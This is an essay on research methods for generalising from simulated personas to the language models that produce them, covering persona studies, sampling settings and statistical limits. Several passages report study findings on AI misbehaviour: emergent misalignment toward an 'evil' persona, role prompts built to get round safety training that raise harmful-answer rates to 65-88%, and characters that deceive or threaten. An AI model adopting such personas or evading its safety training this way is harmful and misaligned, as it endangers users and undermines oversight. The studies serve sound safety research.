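# Generalising from simulated entities to the language model that runs them

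## Models, settings and simulated entities

A large language model is a program that predicts text. When its input begins with a description of a person, it produces what such a person might write or choose. Researchers in economics and psychology use this to run experiments in which one model plays every participant. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo play "a selfless philanthropist" in some conversations and "a ruthless equities trader" in others. Each character played the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give another. On a scale from 0 (keep it all) to 1 (give it all away), the philanthropist and the other altruistic characters averaged 0.44, while the trader and the other competitive characters averaged 0.03.

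The data support the claim that GPT-3.5 Turbo can turn a one-sentence description of a person into choices that fit the description. They do not support calling the model itself generous or stingy, because it played both a stingy trader and a generous philanthropist. Averaging does not help much, because the result depends on the mix of characters. An equal mix of the two groups gives about 0.24, a mix with nine competitive characters for every altruistic one gives 0.07, and nothing in the model makes either mix the right one. Any further conclusion depends on what one means by "the model", by its settings and by the characters it plays.

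### From context to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens it has received are its context, and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each token that might come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes each probability as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, the probability of the next token given the $n$ tokens before it.

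*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a language model calculates its output. A first matrix turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, in each of which an attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text and a second layer reworks the result at each position separately. A last matrix turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers in these matrices are the weights, which are set by training and then stay fixed. A *model*, in the strict sense, is the function that the architecture and the weights define, so two dated releases with different weights are two models even if they share a brand name. Researchers also call a fixed set of weights a checkpoint.

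Getting text out of the probabilities takes a further step, sampling. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $k$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$P(w_{n+1} \dots w_{n+k} \mid w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(w_{n+i} \mid w_1 \dots w_{n+i-1})$$

Some invented numbers show how a role enters. Suppose the text has reached "I will give my partner". With the philanthropist's description at the top, the model might assign 0.70 to "half" and 0.05 to "nothing". With the trader's description there, it might assign 0.04 and 0.90. The weights are the same in both cases and only the context differs. Even so, the philanthropist gives nothing in about one run in twenty, and once that word is in the context it shapes every token after it. (A single conversation is one draw, and can mislead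 about the character as well as about the model.)

A description at the top of a conversation still affects the model's output hundreds of words later because attention lets the model use information from earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links from the 101st token to the 100 positions before it when Meta's Llama 3 70B predicts the next token (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions).

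The characters come from training text about people, such as novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and arguments on web forums. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. Training a network to predict such text pushes it towards modelling many different people, and a role prompt, which describes the character to play, selects among them.

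*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested how distinct simulated characters are, using 145,090 posts and comments by simulated users. A simple classifier used the frequencies of words and letter sequences to pick the persona behind each text from 43 candidates. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing, and it also beat chance by a wide margin within each model's output. Such a classifier can succeed on subject matter alone, since a simulated nurse will mention hospitals, so the result is better evidence that the characters write differently than that they would decide differently. Some role prompts also fail to produce a recognisably new character. In *Back in Style* (2026), a study of the writing style of simulated users, personas with marked habits of speech, such as an anxious one and a technophobe, were easy to tell apart.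 The "busy multitasker" and the "tech-savvy expert", which are defined mainly by what they leave out, were identified no better than chance on any model.

### Simulator and simulacra

Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the *simulator* from the *simulacrum* (plural *simulacra*), which are easy to confuse in the philanthropist and trader case. The simulator is the language model combined with the sampling procedure and a user interface. A simulacrum, or simulated entity, is a character that comes into being when the simulator runs. The terms come from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus.

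On this definition, the simulator includes sampling as well as the weights, so one model at two temperatures makes two simulators. Here, *configuration* means what an experimenter runs, which is one model with its sampling settings and any fixed system prompt (the instruction that an operator places before the conversation).

A simulacrum is also less definite than a character in a finished novel. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The program has not picked anything. It produces answers that fit the answers already given, and each one narrows the range of objects still possible. If the player gives up, reads the solution and then asks the program to generate that last reply again, a different object may appear, equally consistent with everything before. Shanahan and colleagues treat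 roles in the same way. The trader's one-sentence description leaves open whether this trader is patient or rash, and the simulator carries a distribution over traders that successive replies narrow down. Two runs of one role prompt can produce two somewhat different people. (A program that first wrote its choice in a hidden monologue would escape the problem, as Shanahan and colleagues note, and models that reason before answering have room to do that.)

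Shanahan and colleagues then compare the power of the simulator with that of its simulacra. The simulator is far more powerful in that every simulacrum depends on it to exist, and its capacities are at least the sum of those of all the characters it can produce. But they argue that it is also much weaker, because it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". A simulacrum can appear to have them, to the extent that it convincingly plays a character who does.

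An experimenter who sees one character solve a hard problem can infer that the simulator has the capacity to solve it, but can't infer from one greedy character that the simulator is greedy. On this account, the simulator can only have a tendency to produce greedy characters at some rate over some range of prompts, and one character is not enough to estimate that rate.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which are trained only to predict text. They warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down" after further training, and chat models have had a great deal of it. Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, offer an amended account in which a model learns many characters in the first phase of training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers when nobody has assigned another role. They still regard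 the Assistant as a different kind of thing from the network that produces it, but they are unsure how complete their account is. Among the possibilities they discuss are that the network resembles an operating system on which the Assistant runs, with no goals of its own, and that it has its own agency and only acts the Assistant's part.

The amendment matters because Phelps and Russell, working with the earlier picture, held that a model has no "intrinsic" simulacrum and that the helpful assistant typically arises from hidden text at the start of the context. Later training evidently puts a default into the weights as well. Beckmann and Butlin point to emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can push a model into a broadly "evil" persona across unrelated contexts. Changing one set of weights altered behaviour in many contexts, and it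 would be odd to describe that as a fact about a single character. So some statements about a model have content beyond a list of its characters. The default assistant is still one entity among many, though, and a measurement of it alone does not cover the trader.

### Two meanings of "hyperparameter"

Studies of simulated characters often report that a result holds, or fails to hold, across "hyperparameters". These are values that people choose, unlike parameters, which are the weights set by training. *Temperature in SLMs* (Pohlmann, Severo and colleagues, 2025), a study of small language models in computer security, uses the term for two very different kinds of value, those defined before training and those defined at the time of use.

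*Training hyperparameters* include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the order of the data and the random seed. Changing any of these and retraining produces different weights, and so a different model. *Sampling settings* affect how a finished model chooses tokens, without changing its weights. Temperature controls how random each choice is, and top-p and top-k restrict it to the more likely tokens. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) use "hyperparameters" to mean sampling settings in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, where they suggest that a simulated person may need a detailed persona and adjusted hyperparameters to show human habits such as loss aversion.

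A study that uses one finished model varies only the sampling settings, even if it lists many hyperparameters. A result that holds at every temperature is no evidence about the model the same developer would have got by training with a different random seed.

The settings available to users have changed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they have set reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Astra does not offer "none", so an experimenter can vary its reasoning effort but not its temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Someone who ran Opus 4.7 there at temperatures 0 and 1 would have run the same configuration twice, so finding no difference would not show how temperature affects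 the model.

*PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, lists each model's access route, reasoning effort, temperature, top-p and output limit. An asterisk marks values taken from the provider's documented defaults, and a dash marks a field that the researchers did not set and for which they found no documented default. Top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a dash, which shows that part of a configuration can stay unknown even to people who look for it.

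### Five levels of claim

The question about the philanthropist and the trader has five possible answers, from narrowest to broadest. The examples are illustrative, and "this release" means one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| The claim is about | Example | What the study must newly vary |
|---|---|---|
| This entity | "The ruthless equities trader, described in exactly these words, gives away almost nothing at temperature 0.1." | The random draw, through repeated runs of one prompt |
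| Entities of this kind on this configuration | "At temperature 0.1, this release's competitive characters give away almost nothing." | The role prompts within the kind |
| This configuration | "At temperature 0.1, this release's characters of every kind act as their descriptions would lead one to expect." | The kinds of character |
| This model across settings | "This release's characters do so at every setting it accepts." | The sampling settings and system prompt |
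| A class of models | "The characters that chat models produce do so." | The model |

A study cannot detect the effect of something it held constant, so each step to a broader claim needs variation that the previous step did not. Phelps and Russell analysed about 37,000 games using fifteen role prompts (one of them blank), two temperatures and three releases of one product. Another 37,000 games with the same design would make the estimates for those prompts and releases more precise, but would not add a sixteenth prompt or a second developer. A researcher may have good reasons to think that an untested factor makes no difference, but the broader claim then rests on those reasons and not on the data.

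The steps fail in practice. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to re-run nine laboratory studies of human decisions in operations management, with more than four million interactions across many sampling settings. The models' answers tended to cluster on a few options, but in the study's example experiment they spread out as the temperature rose. The claim "This model's simulated subjects nearly all choose alike" could therefore be true of one configuration but not another.

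Pohlmann and colleagues had 21 models sort 24 security incidents into categories and found that temperature made little difference across the models as a group. Gemma 3 4B got 15 right at all four temperatures. On one of the two computers used, Phi-3 3.8B got 14, 10, 6 and 11 right as the temperature went up, while on the other it stayed between 12 and 14. Some of that variation is probably chance, because there were so few incidents. Still, the group result was a poor guide to how Phi-3 performed on the first computer.

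Generalising from one model to a class can go wrong if we assume that a stronger model will do the same thing better. *Back in Style* ranked Claude models by how much more distinct their characters' styles became. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of those models, gained the most, ahead of Claude Opus 5. Anyone who had tested only Opus and assumed that less capable models would gain less would have got the order wrong.

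## Deciding what the claim is about

Machine psychology is the practice of running psychology experiments on language models. Phelps and Russell end their study by listing three things that machine psychology could be the study of. The first is the "mind" of ChatGPT, by which they mean the steps between the input and the output. The second is the human mind, which comparative psychologists have long tried to understand better by studying animals. The third is the simulacra, the characters that exist only while a conversation lasts, which they consider the most important for their own study.

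The data a study needs depends on what its claim is about. A claim about the human mind needs human participants at some point. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that a match between a model's answers and people's answers does not show that the same mechanism produced both, and that researchers must check simulated responses against real human data. Running more simulations would not provide that check. A claim about what happens inside the model is hard to support without access to the network's internal numbers, which in practice requires a model with public weights. A claim about simulacra needs many characters and repeated runs of each.

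Researchers need to choose what their claim is about before they collect data, because that choice determines what to record. Choosing early also makes it less tempting to report results as "GPT-3.5 is cooperative" rather than "characters described as cooperative cooperated" because the first makes a better headline. Phelps and Russell set out to study simulacra, but then conclude that GPT models show "a good understanding of the task environment". That may well be true, but it is a claim about what a model can do, which needs its own kind of evidence.

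### The case against intrinsic behaviour

Phelps and Russell put the simulacra first because they think there is little else to study. What a model writes depends heavily on the prompt, which picks one character from the many the model could produce, none of which is the model's own. They conclude that there is "no *intrinsic* model behaviour", and that a researcher can only sample some of these characters and draw inferences about the rest. Shanahan and colleagues had made a similar point about base models. Users who coax a chatbot into making threats have shown that the model can support nasty characters, but they have not uncovered its real self, since there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

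The argument has a gap, because some behaviour might be intrinsic to the model even if no character is. A novelist is not any one of her characters, yet they may all speak in the same long sentences. A model could likewise have habits that turn up in every character it plays. It could also have a default character, which appears when nobody asks for another.

Phelps and Russell used three control prompts: "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" and a blank. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate, GPT-3.5 behaved much the same with these prompts as it did when playing cooperative characters. Phelps and Russell suggested that returning cooperation for cooperation may be the "default" for GPT models. In the Dictator Game, though, GPT-3.5 gave away less than half as much with the control prompts as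 it did when playing cooperative characters. If GPT-3.5 has a default, "cooperative" describes it well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default inside the networks of three chat models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). With another model's help, they wrote 275 roles, such as lawyer, gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. They put the same 240 questions to every role under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A judge model rated how fully each response played its role, and they discarded those in which the role did not come through.

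For the remaining responses, they recorded the activations at a middle layer, which are the numbers that layer passes on as the model processes text. They averaged these over each role's responses to get a *role vector*, a list of numbers that represents the model playing that role. Some roles got two vectors because the model sometimes played the character outright and sometimes remained an AI with a touch of the character. Each of the three models yielded between 377 and 463 vectors.

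The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Accounting for 70% of the variance took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. It would have taken around 300 if the roles had differed in several hundred unrelated ways.

The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. Lu and colleagues then measured where each model falls by default, when it has no role to play. On a scale from 0 at one extreme role to 1 at the other, the default is 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. The default is therefore extreme on only the first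 of these ten components. They define the *Assistant Axis* as the default's vector minus the average vector of the fully played roles, a direction that lies close to the first component.

Pushing the activations along this axis changes who answers. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. After they pushed the activations away from the Assistant end, the reply came from "Alex Carter", a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

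Lu and colleagues also asked whether the axis predates chat training. They ran responses written by the chat version of Gemma through the base version and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version, where 1 means the same direction. Both versions processed the same words, which weakens this evidence. The result shows that the base model distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it processes their text, but not that it would write the Assistant's lines unprompted. A second experiment comes closer to testing what base models write on their own. Lu and colleagues added the axis from two chat models to the activations of their base versions and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations shifted towards supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. The base models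 evidently already had a type of helpful human, and Lu and colleagues think that later training added other associations, such as being an AI.

All this counts against Phelps and Russell's idea that the helpful assistant comes mainly from hidden text in the context. Lu and colleagues' models stayed in the Assistant's range throughout coding conversations that had no system prompt. Beckmann and Butlin call the Assistant a "privileged persona" for this sort of reason. The finding is limited, though, because none of the three models was a frontier model or a reasoning model, and because the components describe differences among the 275 roles on the list. A list of only office jobs might have produced a different first component.

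### How far the default reaches

How a model behaves by default is a fact about the model, but it doesn't determine how the model's other characters behave. Lu and colleagues put harmful questions to the three models and got harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When they added role prompts designed to get round safety training, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. A researcher who assumed the default rate applied to those characters would have underestimated theirs by a factor of at least fourteen.

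A character's distance from the Assistant helps a little in predicting how often it gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues opened conversations in all 275 roles and followed up with harmful questions. The correlation between the opening reply's position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and the demon, for example, lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

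The default assistant's behaviour can also shift with the type of conversation. All three models drifted away from the Assistant end in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, even though nobody had assigned them a role. A claim that "the default assistant does X" therefore needs to specify the kind of conversation in which it does X.

Habits that all characters share are a separate matter, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, offer a way to think about them. They treat the choice of an action as the product of two factors:

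$$P(a) \propto C(a) \times M(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the character takes action $a$ at a given point in the story. The factor $C(a)$ is how strongly the character calls for that action, and $M(a)$ is how readily the model produces it regardless of the character. Suppose a rash character puts weight 0.8 on pressing a demand and 0.2 on holding back, while the model's own weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the weights gives 0.16 for each action, so the rash character presses only half the time. A cautious character with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would hold back 94% of the time. The model's weights make both characters more cautious than their descriptions.

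The formula proves nothing by itself, since one could choose $C$ to fit any behaviour, but it becomes a real claim if the same $M$ fits many characters. Zhang and colleagues tested for a shared pull by freezing 40 stories partway through and letting six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decisions, they compared each character's action with what the same model did at that moment when given only the character's name, location and factual memories, without the persona. A judge model rated the actions on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force, threat, theft or deception.

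In three out of four decisions, the model without the persona already took an action that the persona would accept. The persona changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. In about one in six, the model held back by default where the persona would have pressed on. But when a persona called for crossing a line, the characters of five of the six models crossed it about four times in five. The replayed stories also tended to stall, and only seven of 240 ended with a goal achieved. This is weaker evidence of caution, because the same supporting software ran every story and may have contributed to the stalling.

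Given these results, a simulated general's decision not to attack is poor evidence about how the model portrays generals, because the model would probably have produced the same decision anyway.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found what may be a physical trace of this carry-over in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Amplifying some of these features brings on Assistant-like behaviour. Gemma kept part of this set of features when it played an assigned role (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), but the set was absent from the middle and later layers when it wrote a story. The evidence is thin, with five such features at the middle layer and two at the later one, but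 it suggests that "You are a trader" and "Write a story about a trader" may produce two different kinds of entity. A claim about simulated traders should therefore make clear which kind the researcher tested.

Phelps and Russell were right that no single character represents the model. But they went too far in concluding that the model has no behaviour of its own, because it has a default behaviour and probably some habits that carry over into its roles.

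### A property of the whole range

Some facts about a model concern all its characters together. One example comes from emergent misalignment, the broad change for the worse that can follow training on insecure code. One explanation is that the training pushes the Assistant towards a darker character and leaves the other characters as they were. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the model also gets worse at telling characters apart and at keeping each one steady, which they call persona-model collapse.

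They tested models from four families: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. For each, they compared the original with a version trained on insecure code and a control trained on secure code. Every version answered 30 questions about morality ten times in each of 100 roles, using a scale from 0 to 5.

After the insecure training, GPT-4o's characters chose 0 or 5, the ends of the scale, for 73% of their answers, up from 19%. The control reached 48%, so harmless training alone produced more than half of the rise.

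Costa and Vicente measured the spread between characters by taking each character's average answer to a question, calculating the standard deviation across characters, and averaging over the questions. The spread grew by 70% on average across the four families. It can grow during a "collapse" because the answers become all-or-nothing. If half the characters used to answer 1 and the other half 4, the standard deviation was 1.5. If they now answer 0 and 5, it is 2.5, or 67% more, though the characters have only become cruder.

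Each character also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the variation between repeated answers, and it fell by 75% on average, against 60% for the controls. A 75% fall means that repeated answers vary four times as much as before, and a 60% fall means two and a half times as much. Large swings were more specific to the harmful training. GPT-4o's ten answers to one question in one role ranged over four points or more in 109 of 3,000 cases after the insecure training, 2 after the secure training and none before either.

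They then turned to the inside of Qwen3 and collected the activations for 1,000 roles. To estimate how many directions the differences between roles really occupy, they used the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give $16/4 = 4$. If the variances are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is the same but the ratio falls to $16/7$, or about 2.3. At the last layer, the ratio in the insecure version was 10.5% below the original, a drop about seven percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between the two was only half a point.

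Moving every role's vector by the same amount leaves this ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift of all the characters towards villainy could not have lowered it. Costa and Vicente grant, however, that a change in the Assistant may not be that simple. The models also did not just become less capable, since none of the four showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge.

The researchers could not have found this by testing a single character. One of the 100 roles was a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. If the researchers had tested only her and found extreme and erratic answers, they could not have known whether the change was in the guide or in the model. The spread between characters and the number of directions are properties of the model that are undefined for a single role, so measuring them requires many roles.

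It is less certain how far the result extends. Costa and Vicente ran each kind of training once per model, so they can't say how much the results would change with another random seed. In further tests on two Qwen models, harmful data on medicine, finance and sport raised the spread by only 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error.

### "Can", "typically" and "never"

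Once it is clear what a claim is about, its wording determines how much evidence it needs. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), a study of how to make a trait hard to bring out, writes the expected strength of a trait $p$ as $E_p(\theta; c, x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $c$ is the persona that the prompt requests and $x$ is the situation. "This model can show the trait" means that the value is high for at least one pair of $c$ and $x$. "It typically shows the trait" is a claim about the average value over some population of pairs. "It never shows the trait" means that the value is zero for every pair.

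One entity is enough to show that a model can do something, because whatever a character does, the model did. The usual worry is that the character got lucky. It may have guessed the right answer to a single four-option question, but a few repetitions or harder questions will settle whether it did. Failure is much less informative than success. A poor result from one character does not show that the model lacks the ability, because, as *LLM Persona Unlearning* points out, a trait that scores low under the default prompt may score high when the prompt asks for it.

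A claim about what a model "typically" does needs a sample from a stated population. The model alone doesn't define that population, but researchers can often define it by how the model is used. Suppose a chat model gives harmful answers to 1% of risky questions by default and to 80% when it plays a hostile role. If users assign such roles in one conversation out of a hundred, the overall rate is $0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 80\%$, or about 1.8%. If they do so in one out of ten, it is 8.9%. Each rate is correct for its own population. A researcher can sample at random from "the role prompts that customers of this service wrote in June", but not from "all possible characters", since nobody can list them. An average over the 275 roles of Lu and colleagues describes only those roles, because no sampling procedure connects them to a wider population.

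Sampling can refute "never", since one counterexample is enough, but it can't establish it. What it can provide is an upper limit. If an entity drawn at random shows some behaviour with probability $p$, then the chance of seeing it in none of $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

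For 450 entities, the approximation gives 3/450, or about 0.67% (the exact figure is 0.66%). A researcher who has run 450 independently sampled entities and never seen the behaviour can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about seven in a thousand draws from that population would show it. That limit allows for more than six thousand cases in a million conversations. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million entities with no occurrences.

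The limit applies to the rate per draw, not to the share of entities capable of the behaviour. Suppose one entity in ten is capable of it, but shows it in only one run out of twenty. The rate per draw is then 0.5%, and a study that runs 450 entities once each has about a one in ten chance of never observing the behaviour.

The limit also holds only for the population the researcher sampled. A low limit for ordinary users' role prompts does not apply to someone searching for a prompt that works. The gap between 4.5% and 65.3% in Lu and colleagues' results shows how much a deliberate choice of role can matter. To justify "never", a researcher needs an argument from how the system works. For instance, if the sampling program blocks a certain token, no character can produce it.

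Finally, the 450 have to be independent. Phelps and Russell's study happens to have 450 participants, but they consist of fifteen role prompts with thirty variations each in details such as capital letters and the partner's pronoun. If the variations on a role all behave alike, the effective sample size is nearer 15 than 450, and the upper limit after seeing no cases is 18%. Even that figure assumes that the fifteen roles are a random sample from a larger population, but Phelps and Russell wrote them to fit five categories.

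## Choosing which simulated entities to test

A random sample needs a list to draw from, or a procedure that gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. Statisticians call this a *sampling frame*. A survey of nurses might use a professional register, but simulated characters have no such register, and many researchers do without a frame. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers that gave language models personas. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed how representative their personas were.

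Without a frame, readers must work out from the design which characters a result covers. Two studies of OpenAI models from 2023 show how to do this. The models are several generations out of date, so the results are of historical interest, but choosing characters is the same problem with newer models.

### Fifteen descriptions, 450 participants

Phelps and Russell began with fifteen role prompts, three in each of five groups. The altruistic group has a selfless philanthropist, a compassionate social worker and a devoted environmentalist. The competitive group has an equities trader, an athlete and an entrepreneur. The selfish group has a strategist, a businessperson and a politician. The cooperative group has a team player, a negotiator and a community organiser. The control group has the three control prompts already described.

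They then varied the presentation of the game in six ways:

- whether the character had to explain its choices
- whether the options went by colours, number words or numerals
- whether the text was in capitals, lower case or normal case
- whether the partner was "he", "she" or "they"
- which option came first
- which label meant "cooperate"

That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 possible formats. Testing all of them with every role would have taken too many games, so Phelps and Russell drew 30 formats at random for each role prompt. They count each role prompt combined with one of its 30 formats as a "participant", which gives 450 participants, 90 in each group.

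Every participant played a Dictator Game, in which it chose one of five donations, and a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the other player nothing. The partner was a script that always cooperated, always defected or played tit for tat, copying the participant's previous move. One version of tit for tat started by cooperating and another by defecting.

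The July 2024 preprint by Phelps and Russell gives the number of repeats as three in one place and four in another. The journal version, published in March 2025, gives three throughout, which fits the total of 32,400 games. Four partners, three repeats, three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo and two temperatures (0.1 and 0.6) make 72 games per participant. Four repeats would have brought the total to 43,200. The Dictator Game had no partner scripts, so it took 8,100 games.

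| Group | Mean share given away (Dictator Game) | Mean share of rounds cooperating (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

To test the differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Phelps and Russell fitted a mixed model, which combines effects that all participants share with a separate baseline for each participant:

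$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_{\text{group, partner, release}} + u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that participant $i$ cooperates in a given round, $\beta$ takes one value for each combination of group, partner and release, and $u_i$ is the participant's deviation from that value. The fraction $p_i/(1-p_i)$ is the *odds* of cooperating. For the Dictator Game, where nearly all donations were zero or two dollars, they used a similar model for ordered choices.

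They found no significant effect of temperature in either game, but this does not show that temperature has no effect. In the Dictator Game, the estimated effect was 0.14 with a standard error of 0.10.

The three releases differed, contrary to Phelps and Russell's prediction. When the June 2023 release played the altruists, their odds of cooperating with a partner who always defected were about a sixth of their odds with a tit-for-tat partner who opened by cooperating. With the November release, the ratio was about a half, and the altruists cooperated at least three-quarters of the time with every kind of partner. The selfish characters cooperated more with cooperative partners in the two earlier releases, but the November release showed no significant effect of this kind. The means in the table pool all three releases, so they may not describe any one of them.

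### What the 90 altruists have in common

Phelps and Russell write that they used statistics to make inferences about "the general population of simulacra", but also that they created their characters "intuitively (without a formal system in place)". The characters are therefore not a random sample, which the inference requires.

Phelps and Russell's results do generalise from the 30 formats to all 216, because they had a complete list of the formats and gave each an equal chance of selection. The 216 are an odd population, since a third of the prompts are entirely in capitals. The formats may also have a large effect on cooperation. In the fitted model, the participants' baselines have a variance of 0.975. If a typical participant in some condition cooperates half the time, one whose baseline is a standard deviation higher cooperates 73% of the time, and one whose baseline is a standard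 deviation lower cooperates 27% of the time. Phelps and Russell attribute this variation to the formats, but their model has no term for the individual role prompt, so the variance also includes any difference between, say, the philanthropist and the social worker.

The 90 participants are three altruistic characters, each tested in 30 formats, so the sample contains three altruists rather than 90.

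Phelps and Russell in a sense sampled many more than three characters, since two runs of one role prompt can produce somewhat different people. But all of the variants come from the same three sentences, which are similar. Each describes someone with a worthy vocation in emphatic terms ("selfless", "compassionate", "devoted"). None describes a parent who would do anything for her children but gives nothing to strangers, or a man who helps when somebody asks him, and running the philanthropist prompt again will not produce either of them.

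Phelps and Russell wrote three prompts per group so that their results would not depend on the phrasing of a single description. Three prompts are enough to show that no single description produced the whole effect, but too few to estimate how much altruists vary. The cooperative group's mean donation of 0.38 could come from three characters who each gave about that much, or from two who gave slightly more than half and one who gave nothing. The competitive group's mean of 0.03 is more informative because donations can't be negative, so none of its three characters can have averaged more than about 0.1.

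Some of the characters could also have been grouped differently. The "competitive" trader "prioritizes personal gain" and the "selfish" strategist puts his own success above all else, so another researcher might well have put the trader in the selfish group. Phelps and Russell report that the selfish characters cooperated more than the competitive ones (0.41 against 0.34), and present this as a difference between the two dispositions. Since each group had only three prompts and the wording was so similar, the result may only reflect how those six prompts were written.

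The label "altruistic" describes the prompts better than the behaviour. At least half of the altruists' donations were exactly half the money, which looks more like fairness than selflessness. The instructions may have led them to give less, since every player was told, "The object is to earn money for yourself". Phelps and Russell used the same wording for all groups so that it could not explain differences between them, but this meant they tested altruists only in a game whose stated aim conflicts with the altruists' description.

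The study supports the broad contrast much better than the fine ones. Six characters whose descriptions stress helping or working with others gave away around 40% of the money, and six whose descriptions stress their own advantage gave away around 4%. But the study does not support a figure such as "altruistic entities cooperate 67% of the time", because three other altruists might have cooperated at a different rate.

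### The control prompts and the default

Phelps and Russell suggest that *conditional reciprocity*, or returning cooperation for cooperation, may be the default for GPT models. They base this on the three control prompts. The small number of prompts matters less here than it did for the altruists, because a single prompt could reveal the default if it really assigned no role.

It is less clear that any of the three prompts is free of a role. "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" assigns one. "You are a helpful assistant" shares the word "helpful" with the first cooperative prompt. The blank prompt comes closest to having no role, particularly as Phelps and Russell used no system prompt, but the game text still included an instruction to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier", though none had been. The published means pool the three prompts, so they don't show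 whether the blank prompt produced similar results to the other two.

The evidence for reciprocity is mixed. In all three releases, the control characters' odds of cooperating with a constant defector were only about 30% of their odds with a tit-for-tat partner who opened by cooperating. But their cooperation did not differ significantly between the constant defector and a tit-for-tat partner who opened by defecting. A careful reciprocator would cooperate more with the tit-for-tat partner, who returns cooperation from the second round onwards. Phelps and Russell had predicted that their cooperative characters would cooperate in about one round in six with the constant defector and in half the rounds with this tit-for-tat partner, but those characters did not distinguish the two either. It is more exact to say that the control characters cooperated more with partners who opened by cooperating.

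In *Nicer than Humans*, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 played 100-round games against opponents who moved at random, with varying levels of hostility. All three models tended not to defect first, and they favoured cooperation only when the opponent seldom defected. This independent evidence makes it less likely that Phelps and Russell's result came from the wording of their control prompts, but it still covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

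### Refusals change the sample

Choosing the characters does not completely determine the sample, because some games yield no usable data. Phelps and Russell analysed 29,146 of the 32,400 Prisoner's Dilemma games. They excluded the other 10% because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer.

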